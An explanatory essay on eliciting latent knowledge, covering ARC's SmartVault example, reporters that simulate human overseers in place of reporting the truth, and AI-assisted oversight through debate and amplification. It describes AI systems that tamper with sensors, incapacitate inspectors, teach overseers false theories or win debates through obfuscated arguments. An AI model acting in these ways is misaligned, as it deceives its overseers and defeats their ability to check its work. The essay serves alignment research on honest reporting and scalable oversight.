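# Training an AI to report what it knows, using labels from humans who have AI help

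## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

A model that forecasts events may rely on facts that its human overseers cannot see, and those facts may not appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training the model so that its answers about such facts agree with the information behind its forecasts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its usual form. The report went through a series of training methods and described a way each could fail.

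One of those methods uses AI assistants to help the humans who supply the training answers understand more. ARC came to it after two simpler methods failed, and the purpose of the assistance is hard to see without knowing how those methods failed.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

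The core of that system is a learned model called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Humans rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then runs through many candidate sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video rates well. Paul Christiano had already described much the same arrangement in an essay, *My research methodology*. He called it an "unaligned benchmark", meaning a plausible way to build a useful system without safety measures, to be used as a comparison for safer designs.

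A human can follow some action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and the human can judge those only by the video. The video can show a safe diamond even if the real one is gone. The blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the simplest example, a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. A plan that swaps in a fake diamond or corrupts the camera feed can earn the same rating as a plan that stops the robber, and the search does not favour the plan that keeps the diamond.

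Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another, but they don't want to depend on this. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors together, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is in an arms race with it. Sending a human inspector to the vault amounts to adding another sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

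The predictor, though, already has the missing information in some form. If it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the camera has stopped showing the room, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. When ARC says that the model "knows" about the tampering, it means little more than that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the tampering, and that the model predicts better as a result. Real networks seem to have such features. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a language model's hidden states predicted whether a statement was true even when its output text was misleading.

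ARC proposes adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked.

The reporter has to learn from examples, but humans cannot supply reliable answers for the cases that matter most. The simplest method is to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault using plans that people can follow, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. Humans can label these cases confidently, and the developers hope that a reporter that answers them correctly will also answer correctly when the plans become too complicated to follow. There is some reason for this hope, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and the most natural way for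 the reporter to answer questions might be to put the result into words.

### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how the hope could fail, ARC pictures both the predictor and the human as reasoning with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from some nodes to others and no loops. An arrow means that one variable depends directly on another. For each node the net gives the probability of each value given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, and the probability of a complete state of the world is the product of these:

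P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, then infers the other nodes to predict the second part of the video. The human sees the whole video and the actions, infers the nodes of a different net, and uses the relevant ones to answer questions.

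Suppose a human net has three nodes: whether a theft happens, whether somebody tampers with the camera, and whether the final picture shows the diamond. The human puts the chance of theft at 1 in 10 and of tampering at 1 in 1,000, treats the two as independent, and assumes that the picture shows the diamond unless there is a theft without tampering. The picture then shows the diamond with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.9001. Given that it does, the probability of a theft is 0.1 × 0.001 / 0.9001, or about 1 in 9,000, so the human says the diamond is safe. If the actions are too complicated for the human to follow, they don't change that estimate. The predictor may have inferred from those same actions that tampering and theft are both nearly certain, while forecasting the same picture.

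ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the human's nodes. For example, the human may have one node for the diamond's location, with options such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and checks which of the human's options covers its location. In the three-node example, the direct translator reports the theft.

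The human simulator is an unwanted reporter that ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then runs the human's own inference on them and gives the answer a human would have reached. In the three-node example, it reports that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference between a human simulator and a direct translator with two worlds that produce identical videos. In one the diamond is untouched, and in the other the camera has been hacked and the diamond is gone. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because it works from the same observations. A direct translator answers "yes" when the diamond is untouched and "no" when it is gone.

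The training data leave out that second world, because they contain only cases where humans can tell what happened. In those cases, what a human would believe matches the truth, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the labels don't determine which of the two training will find. If the humans make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

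Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would err in some situation outside it. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Their example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels that are always right. The model may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the difference shows only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. The problem arises even though the proof assumes that human and AI divide the world into the same variables, which is an easier case than ARC's scenario. But the theorem shows only that training may produce a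 simulator, and it depends on the indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, for instance through a regularizer, a penalty that steers training towards simple or fast solutions. With labels like these, any advantage for the direct translator has to come from such preferences.

ARC's research has shifted since 2021, largely to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, but the problem remains open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to questions about hidden variables if it names them in the same language as observed ones, but acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved".

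### The builder and the breaker

ARC works on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world, the test case, in which the method might go wrong. The builder says which reporter ought to emerge in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The builder may then ask for more details and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise the builder needs a new method. The breaker won one round of this game with the argument about easy cases.

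The breaker's scenario has to be possible, but it need not be likely. ARC insists on this because a method that works on roughly human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Nobody at ARC believes that a real network will turn out to be one tidy Bayes net. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the nets "just one test case", chosen because they allow precise argument, and mentions others, such as deduction from premises that a neural network generates. In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends such toy cases by arguing that powerful models will probably contain steps resembling logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on messier reasoning. This seems reasonable, but a win for the breaker shows only that a method carries no guarantee, not how often it would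 fail on the networks people actually train.

The breaker has restrictions too. ARC disregards perverse reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana", because it thinks any realistic regularizer would remove them. A counterexample must also involve an unambiguously wrong answer to a question that the model understands and has a better answer to. It can involve a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people could argue about whether the original diamond is still there. ARC would also reject a counterexample about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, because the concept is too vague to give clear right answers. ARC calls this restricted problem "narrow" ELK. It lets the model leave a great deal unexplained, as long as the model doesn't report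 that a missing diamond is in the room.

The builder's method must be competitive. It may use only a little more computation than training the same predictor with no safety measures, and the finished model must run about as fast and predict about as well. If honest reporting made a system many times more expensive, somebody would have a strong incentive to build a cheaper, riskier one. This requirement also rules out some tempting answers, such as having humans study the predictor for a thousand years.

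Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting this worst-case standard exists. When ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022, it received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for ideas that avoided the counterexamples it had already listed. It then published new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas.

### A human who plans the tampering

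The easy cases cannot separate the two reporters, so the builder next looks for harder cases where someone still knows the right answer. A trusted human takes over the actuators and tries to fool the other humans watching. This operator, rather than the watchers, then labels what happened.

The operator's advantage over the watchers comes from having made the plan, and doesn't require being any cleverer. Christiano and colleagues in fact assume that all the humans share one Bayes net. Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities in the camera's software that a human could think of after looking for a while. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds the attack on number 9. A watcher who goes through the same footage and actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is sound. If the watcher's three ideas were drawn at random from the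 100, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time.

A reporter that simulates the watcher therefore gives the wrong answer in most of these cases, and the operator's label shows the error. The direct translator answers correctly whenever the predictor has detected the tampering. The operator may occasionally find a trick that also fools the predictor, which makes the direct translator answer wrongly. On balance, though, the new labels favour the direct translator, whereas earlier labels did not distinguish the two reporters.

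The breaker replies with a better simulator. Everything the operator did took place within the human Bayes net, and the watcher would follow the plan if the operator explained it. The breaker can therefore propose a reporter that still works from the predicted video and the actions, and still uses the human's net, but searches it far more thoroughly than any watcher would. In effect, this reporter checks for all 100 vulnerabilities and finds that the actions exploit number 9, so its answer matches the operator's label.

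A perfect search of this kind is infeasible. *KNET* (2013) notes, citing a 1987 result by Cooper, that inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. For example, if an operator encrypts a message, a watcher with the same knowledge might need an astronomical amount of time to recover the text. But the breaker needs only a reporter that performs best-effort inference, drawing the best conclusions it can from the observations with limited computation.

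This reporter may do as well in training as the direct translator even if it is imperfect. If the operator's attack succeeds and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, then the predictor must have identified the vulnerability, and ARC argues that a good enough search of the human net would identify it too. If the predictor missed the attack, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong, because the predictor has no knowledge of the attack to translate. Either way, the operator's labels give the direct translator no advantage. The weak point is the assumption that a search with limited computation can find what the predictor finds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge "important subtleties" here, which depend on how much computation the search needs.

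If that assumption holds, the two reporters differ only on attacks that the human net cannot represent at all. ARC's example is an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory. It happens under conditions that look innocuous to any human, through physical principles that no human understands. This is a fair counterexample under the rules because humans still understand the question of whether the diamond is in the room, even though they can't understand how it left. The predictor's net covers the transistors, so the direct translator reports the theft. The best-effort reporter can check every vulnerability a human could ever think of and find nothing. More footage from human operators would not help, because an operator could set off such an attack only by accident and would then be as surprised as the people watching. To label it correctly, the operator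 would have to understand physics that humans have not yet worked out, so ARC brings in AI assistants.

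## How AI help would improve the training labels

ARC's next strategy is to train AI assistants that teach human operators about parts of the world humans do not yet understand. The operators use what they learn to plan attacks, then label the results, and the developers train the reporter on those labels. An operator with this kind of help is called an assisted overseer.

In ARC's picture, the teaching changes the human Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues call all the normal ways people make such changes "doing science". One person may read a book or work through a thought experiment, while a society collects observations, proposes hypotheses and runs experiments. Human science might fall far behind an AI that learns very quickly, so the assistants would automate as much of that science as possible. ARC expects this to happen while the predictor is still in training, so that human understanding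 grows as the predictor learns. ARC leaves most other details open.

### From an invisible attack to a labelled one

Before the assistants help, the human net has no node for the physical effect behind the transistor attack. ARC does not work through how the assistants would teach the human about this effect, but it might go like this. One assistant finds rare memory errors in a spare copy of the camera's computer and proposes that a certain pattern of electrical activity causes them. Other assistants design experiments to test this. The human sees the errors appear when the hypothesis predicts them and not otherwise, and asks questions until the explanation makes sense. The human net now has a node for this kind of memory corruption, with arrows into it from the vault's actuators and an arrow from it to the camera picture.

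The human then operates the vault, choosing actions that corrupt the camera's memory, freeze the picture of the diamond and let an accomplice carry the real one away. The video looks normal, but the human planned the theft. They therefore answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still in the room, and that answer becomes the label.

The best-effort reporter, which made the previous strategy fail, gets this case wrong because the original human net does not contain the effect. The table compares the reporters on three thefts that the predictor has detected.

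| Theft in the training data | Simulator of an unaided watcher | Best-effort search of the unaided human's net | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious theft by a weak AI | "gone" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Camera hack planned by an unaided operator | usually "safe" | "gone" | "gone" |
| Transistor attack planned by an assisted operator | "safe" | "safe" | "gone" |

The penalty for such a mistake can be large. Suppose training scores each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the correct label. In the three-node net described earlier, a human who sees the diamond in the picture puts the chance of a theft at about 1 in 9,000. A reporter that repeats this estimate has a loss of about 9.1 on the transistor attack, while a direct translator that gives the theft a 99% probability has a loss of 0.01. Even if only one training case in 1,000 is like this, the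 average losses differ by about 0.009, whereas they did not differ under the earlier labels.

The new labels penalize any reporter that relies on what humans understood before they had help, but not one that simulates the overseer with AI help. ARC uses that second reporter as a counterexample to this strategy too.

### What the human checks

All of this depends on honest assistants. A misaligned assistant could teach the operator a false theory, and the operator would then confidently mislabel cases. That is worse than no labels for those cases, because wrong labels favour a human simulator.

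ARC mentions debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as proposals for training assistants safely. Very roughly, all three train AI systems only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller parts, until a human can evaluate the smallest parts directly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each does better by exposing the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function step by step. The second disputes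 one step, a call to a software library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library the live system uses. The human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. In the transistor lesson, the last point in dispute might be one reading from one experiment.

Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can settle a problem of size n with only about log n looks at the transcript. Having an opponent also seems to help in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than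 with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Iterated amplification, as the researcher Beth Barnes explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021), starts by training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks that the person can do alone. The person then takes on a bigger task, splits it up and gives the parts to the model. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, then repeat the process with the second model as the helper. If every task splits into ten parts, three rounds of splitting produce 1,000 small tasks, but the person never handles more than ten answers at once. To find out whether a pattern of electrical activity corrupts memory, for example, the person might ask whether the errors exceed the normal rate and whether heat could explain them, then combine the answers.

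Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to judging work. A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and developers use its predictions to train another AI. To rate the design of a difficult experiment, a human might have one assistant check the statistics and another look for earlier results, with both assistants trained on ratings of simpler work. The human uses their reports to rate the whole design, and a new reward model learns from that rating. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both this method and amplification as splitting hard evaluation into parts that humans can supervise and recombine. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that amplification relies on humans to do the splitting, which they may not manage for superhuman tasks, and that in recursive reward modelling, errors in a simple reward model may spread to later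 models built on it.

ARC does not argue that any of these proposals works. It says that there "may not be a viable way to safely train such AI assistants", but it assumes the best case, in which the assistants do science as well as their abilities and resources allow and describe the results honestly. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he had come to think that the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if both succeed. The assumption makes the breaker's task harder, but it also means that if the breaker still wins, the builder cannot defend the strategy by promising more honest assistants.

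### Obfuscated arguments

A developer using the strategy could not assume that the assistants are honest, and there is reason to doubt that debate would make them honest. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and devised rules against most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which does not know how the debate continued.

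They found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step must be wrong but neither can find it. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows with a quick test that the number has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater denies it, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to keep narrowing the range until they found the factors, and no known method can factor a number of this size in a feasible time.

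Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. The physics debates worried them more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. Either the answer was right or the debater now has many plausible false claims to defend it with.

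Checking steps at random rarely exposes a false step in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten of them finds it 1% of the time. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

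Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or stays correct unless many steps fail. They thought this might limit amplification as much as debate, and that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in steps the layperson can verify. An assistant might likewise know about the transistor effect from patterns in millions of measurements and have no step-by-step case for it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that such a case can exist but be too long for the AI to write out, even though the AI's own version is short.

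### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability for each subclaim, not find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This continues until a subclaim is simple enough for a human to judge.

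Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose Bob gives a subclaim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its parts imply 0.6. Alice gains points in proportion to the 0.3 difference if she said 0.9 was too high, and loses as many if she said it was too low. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces Bob's new estimate. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover all her earlier losses once Bob's estimate is checked against the truth.

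Alice now earns very little from an obfuscated argument. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice cannot pick one for which that estimate is clearly wrong.

The main theorem covers questions that break down over d rounds into q subclaims at a time. Its guarantee for an honest Alice rests on two assumptions. The first is that some strategy available to her answers the question and all the subclaims correctly, on all but a fraction γ of questions. The second is that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from true to false or the reverse, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If stability also holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, the theorem guarantees, on at least 1 − 2γ of them and against any Bob at all,

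Alice's expected score ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

For a dishonest Alice, the theorem assumes neither stability nor subclaims that she can answer. Whatever her strategy, there is a Bob who holds her average score to

Alice's average score ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. From these bounds the paper derives a result about training. If honest, stable arguments are available for nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, then Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, for a small ε that depends on how rarely those conditions fail. A revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which came from the way the preprint defined stability.

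How much this helps depends on ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with 99 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 99. If an honest Alice has only the proof, she can lose, because Bob can doubt each step slightly and reject the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. But the human would miss some true lessons. An assistant could teach the transistor effect through many independent experiments, but perhaps not through one long derivation. The paper suggests that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that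 rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The other drawback is the amount of computation Bob must do. In the theorem's bound, it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The method therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time, and a literature of 99 studies would have to be grouped somehow.

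*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits for the same class of stable problems. Instead of estimating probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with weights that he calculates from the structure of the argument. If Alice's original answer is wrong, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, whereas a full search with 99 subclaims at each step would cover 970,299 of them. Honesty is now the best policy on each individual question, whatever the other side does, while the earlier theorem applied only to averages. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions, so the need for stable arguments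 is not specific to one design.

Whether real models would learn to play honestly is less clear. Guan and Hou tried and failed to train prover-estimator debate with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about long passages of text. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes, and they never tested an argument with a deliberately hidden flaw. They also used other language models as the final judge, which may matter given the findings of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experiment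 is therefore weak evidence about what today's much stronger models could learn.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more general difficulty in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Earlier proofs show that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that debaters can find it when they have to learn how the judge decides by observing its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can never learn. They also show that, for some problems a learner could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the error rate of the feedback.

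## The counterexample of a reporter that simulates the assisted overseer

Even with honest assistants, the breaker can describe a bad reporter that fits the training data. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the network's error on some data, nudges each of the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. The argument goes like this:

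1. Gradient descent produced the predictor's model of the world. It kept whatever helped to predict the data, whether or not a human could follow it.
2. Science produced the assisted overseer's model of the world. Humans and their assistants changed it only in ways the humans understood.
3. Nothing guarantees that gradient descent and science acquire the same knowledge for the same amount of computation.
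4. The method has to be competitive, so developers can spend only a limited amount of computation on the assistants.
5. The predictor may therefore rely on facts that the overseer has not learned when the budget runs out, and some of those facts may allow a theft that the overseer would not notice.
6. A reporter could do best-effort inference in the best human-understandable model that the budget allows, and do it well enough to match every training label.
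7. So a reporter could have a perfect training score and still answer that the diamond is safe when a theft depends on facts outside the overseer's model.

This reporter is the assisted-overseer simulator. Christiano and colleagues still call it a "human simulator" for convenience, but it draws on much more science than any unaided human knows. Like the simpler simulators, it takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, but it uses a different model to interpret them.

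In the SmartVault, this reporter would catch the transistor attack, because the assistants have taught humans about the effect. But suppose the predictor has also learned a regularity that determines when the camera will repeat old frames. The regularity involves thousands of electrical signals around the building and has no short description, and the assistants did not find it in time. A plan that exploits it passes every check the assisted overseer could think of, so the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. It doesn't have to explain the regularity, because the question is only where the diamond is, and the predictor has already inferred that.

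As with the transistor attack before the assistants helped, an operator could add such a theft to the training data only by luck, and would then label it "safe". Christiano and colleagues admit that when actions exploit an unknown effect so neatly, a more likely explanation than luck is that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions. But they think the reporter could quite plausibly keep answering like an operator who noticed nothing, because it never saw anything so improbable in training.

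### Counting the errors

To compare the reporters, suppose there are 1,000 training cases. In 900 of them, any observer can tell what happened. Another 80 are thefts that an unaided human would notice only by checking every possibility, and the last 20 are thefts that only an assisted human would notice. After deployment, there are ten thefts from the vault that even the assisted human would miss. The predictor detects every theft, all the training labels are correct, and each simulator answers "safe" whenever the human it simulates would notice no theft.

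| Reporter | Errors on 900 clear cases | Errors on 80 harder cases | Errors on 20 assisted cases | Total training errors | Errors on 10 deployment cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the observer | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Simulator of the exhaustive unaided human | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Assisted-overseer simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

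All four reporters score equally well on the 900 clear cases. The 80 cases from unaided operators rule out the simulator of the observer, and the 20 from assisted operators rule out the simulator of the exhaustive human. The other two reporters score equally well on the whole training set.

More assistance would help, but the same problem would remain. Suppose the extra assistance taught the overseer to recognise four of the ten deployment thefts, and the developers staged four similar thefts and added them to the training set. A simulator of the old overseer would now make four training errors. A simulator of the newly taught overseer would make none, but it would still miss the other six thefts in deployment.

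Ten errors in 1,010 cases is an error rate of about 1%, but the rate can be much higher among the plans the vault chooses, because it searches for plans that lead to a video of a safe diamond. Suppose it considers a million plans and only 20 lead to such a video. Ten of these stop the robber, and ten are thefts of the kind that nobody would notice. If the owner also requires the reporter to say that the diamond is safe, the direct translator leaves only the ten good plans, while the assisted-overseer simulator leaves all 20, so a plan drawn at random from them loses the diamond half the time.

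In the table, the direct translator also has a perfect training score, so the labels don't favour the simulator over the direct translator. The counterexample shows that training on these labels does not rule out the bad reporter, which is enough for the breaker to win under ARC's rules. It doesn't show that training will find the bad reporter, or even that this is likely.

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues has the same limitation, and it doesn't give a probability that training will produce the simulator. The proof also assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, so it leaves out how much computation each reporter needs, which might well favor one reporter over the other in practice.

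In one respect, though, the theorem covers more than ARC's argument. Its evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it cannot observe everything. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them observed it until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846 and corrected its calculated position by one degree. AI assistants could give overseers new instruments as well as new theories, but Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable. An overseer who understood the world as well as the predictor does could still be wrong about something that no instrument recorded.

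Mistaken labels would again favour the simulator. If an operator accidentally set off one of the ten unnoticeable thefts during training and labelled it "safe", only the direct translator would have a training error. Friedl and colleagues prove a second theorem, that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all changes to its environment is a simulator. A single accident may not be learnable, but a systematic gap in the overseer's understanding could be. ARC's counterexample does not need such mistakes, and the table assumes there are none.

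### Simulating the limit of assistance

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals from the public, many people suggested more AI assistance, or debates that would expose a misleading simulator. In *ELK prize results*, ARC replied that its human simulator already allows for this, because it reproduces the limit of a repeated process in which each AI helps people train the next one.

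Humans without help first train an assistant on work they can judge. The assistant teaches them things they didn't know, so they can judge harder work and train a stronger assistant. The limit is the understanding they approach as they repeat these steps.

A simulator of the limit is harder to detect than the simulator in the table. The latter copies one overseer, so a builder who adds another round of assistance can produce cases that it gets wrong. A simulator of the limit would get those cases right, because its model already includes whatever another round would teach.

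The same reasoning defeats a proposal to train on a series of better and better overseers. H(n) is the overseer at stage n, and we assume that its judgments become correct once n is large enough. Developers train the reporter on labels from H(1) to H(5) and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. But it might learn to simulate H(8) instead. If H(8) agrees with all the training labels, and is simpler and faster to simulate than the direct translator is to run, nothing in training favours the direct translator. If H(8) also overlooks some kinds of tampering, a reporter that simulates it won't report them.

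The developers could try to prevent this by attaching the stage number to every label and keeping the mistakes of the early stages in the data. A reporter that simulates H(8) would then do badly because it would not repeat H(2)'s mistakes. The reporter would have to learn how the judgments depend on the stage number, and the developers could ask it for the judgments of stage 1,000. But no overseer at stage 1,000 ever labelled anything. The Alignment Research Center expects the simplest successful reporter to model how people produced the data, and in such a model the most likely explanation for the number 1,000 may be that somebody entered it by accident. The answer would then describe what happens after a data-entry error, which would not help the developers find out whether the diamond is safe.

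The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the stronger definition has drawbacks. A simulator of the limit may be too slow or too complex for training to select it. It may also answer every question correctly, in which case it isn't a bad reporter. The Alignment Research Center leaves it to the builder to show that the simulator is complex and that this complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

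This definition is also in tension with the budget. Another Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes facts that humans could understand "eventually given enough time or enough AI assistance" but not with the computation available. If the chain of assistants could run without a budget, its limit might include all those facts, and a simulator of it would report every theft. To be a counterexample, the simulator has to copy an overseer who still lacks some of the predictor's knowledge. So either the limit means the most that the chain can reach within the budget, or the chain must stop short of the predictor's knowledge however long it runs. ARC argues for a gap within the budget, and a gap that no amount of assistance could close would need a separate argument.

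### Testing the premises

Developers already train large networks with gradient descent, so it is hard to dispute that it would produce the predictor's model. They could train only predictors whose reasoning humans can follow, but if a less comprehensible predictor forecasts better, somebody else will have a reason to build it. Christiano and colleagues mention a milder hope that developers might need gradient descent only for narrow models, such as one of how transistors behave, and could keep the overall picture of the world in human terms. They set this aside because they want a method that works even if AI systems quickly build broad and incomprehensible models.

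The description of human science is more open to challenge. It assumes that people change their model only in ways they understand, but they could also adopt wholesale a model found by gradient descent. The proposal called imitative generalization is based on this idea, and Christiano and colleagues treat it as a separate strategy. Here they use "human-understandable" in what they call a more naive sense, in which having a network that predicts well does not count as understanding.

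The budget is limited because the method must be competitive, and it may be tighter than it first seems. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like the extra cost to grow more slowly than the predictor's cost. Suppose, for illustration, that it could grow only with the square root of the predictor's cost. A predictor that costs 10,000 units would allow 100 units for everything else, or 1%. One that costs a million units would allow 1,000, or 0.1%. As the predictor grew, humans would have more to learn from it, but the budget for teaching them would be a smaller fraction of its cost.

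Some of the cost of the assistants need not count against the method. A company might train AI systems to do science for commercial reasons and then use the same systems to help its overseers. The method's budget would then have to cover only the extra work of applying them to the vault and explaining the results. This could greatly increase the effective budget, but it would not guarantee that the overseers learn everything the predictor uses.

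The breaker also needs the gap in the overseer's knowledge to allow tampering. The predictor might know more than any human about how dust settles on the camera lens, but that wouldn't help a thief. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists further assumptions about such cases. For some sequences of actions, the predictor predicts tampering while nothing looks suspicious in the human's model. Once the tampering has happened, there may be no further action that reveals it, because the thief has disconnected the cameras and actuators from the building and connected them to a convincing simulation. Undetectable thefts may also not resemble detectable ones in any way that humans could recognise.

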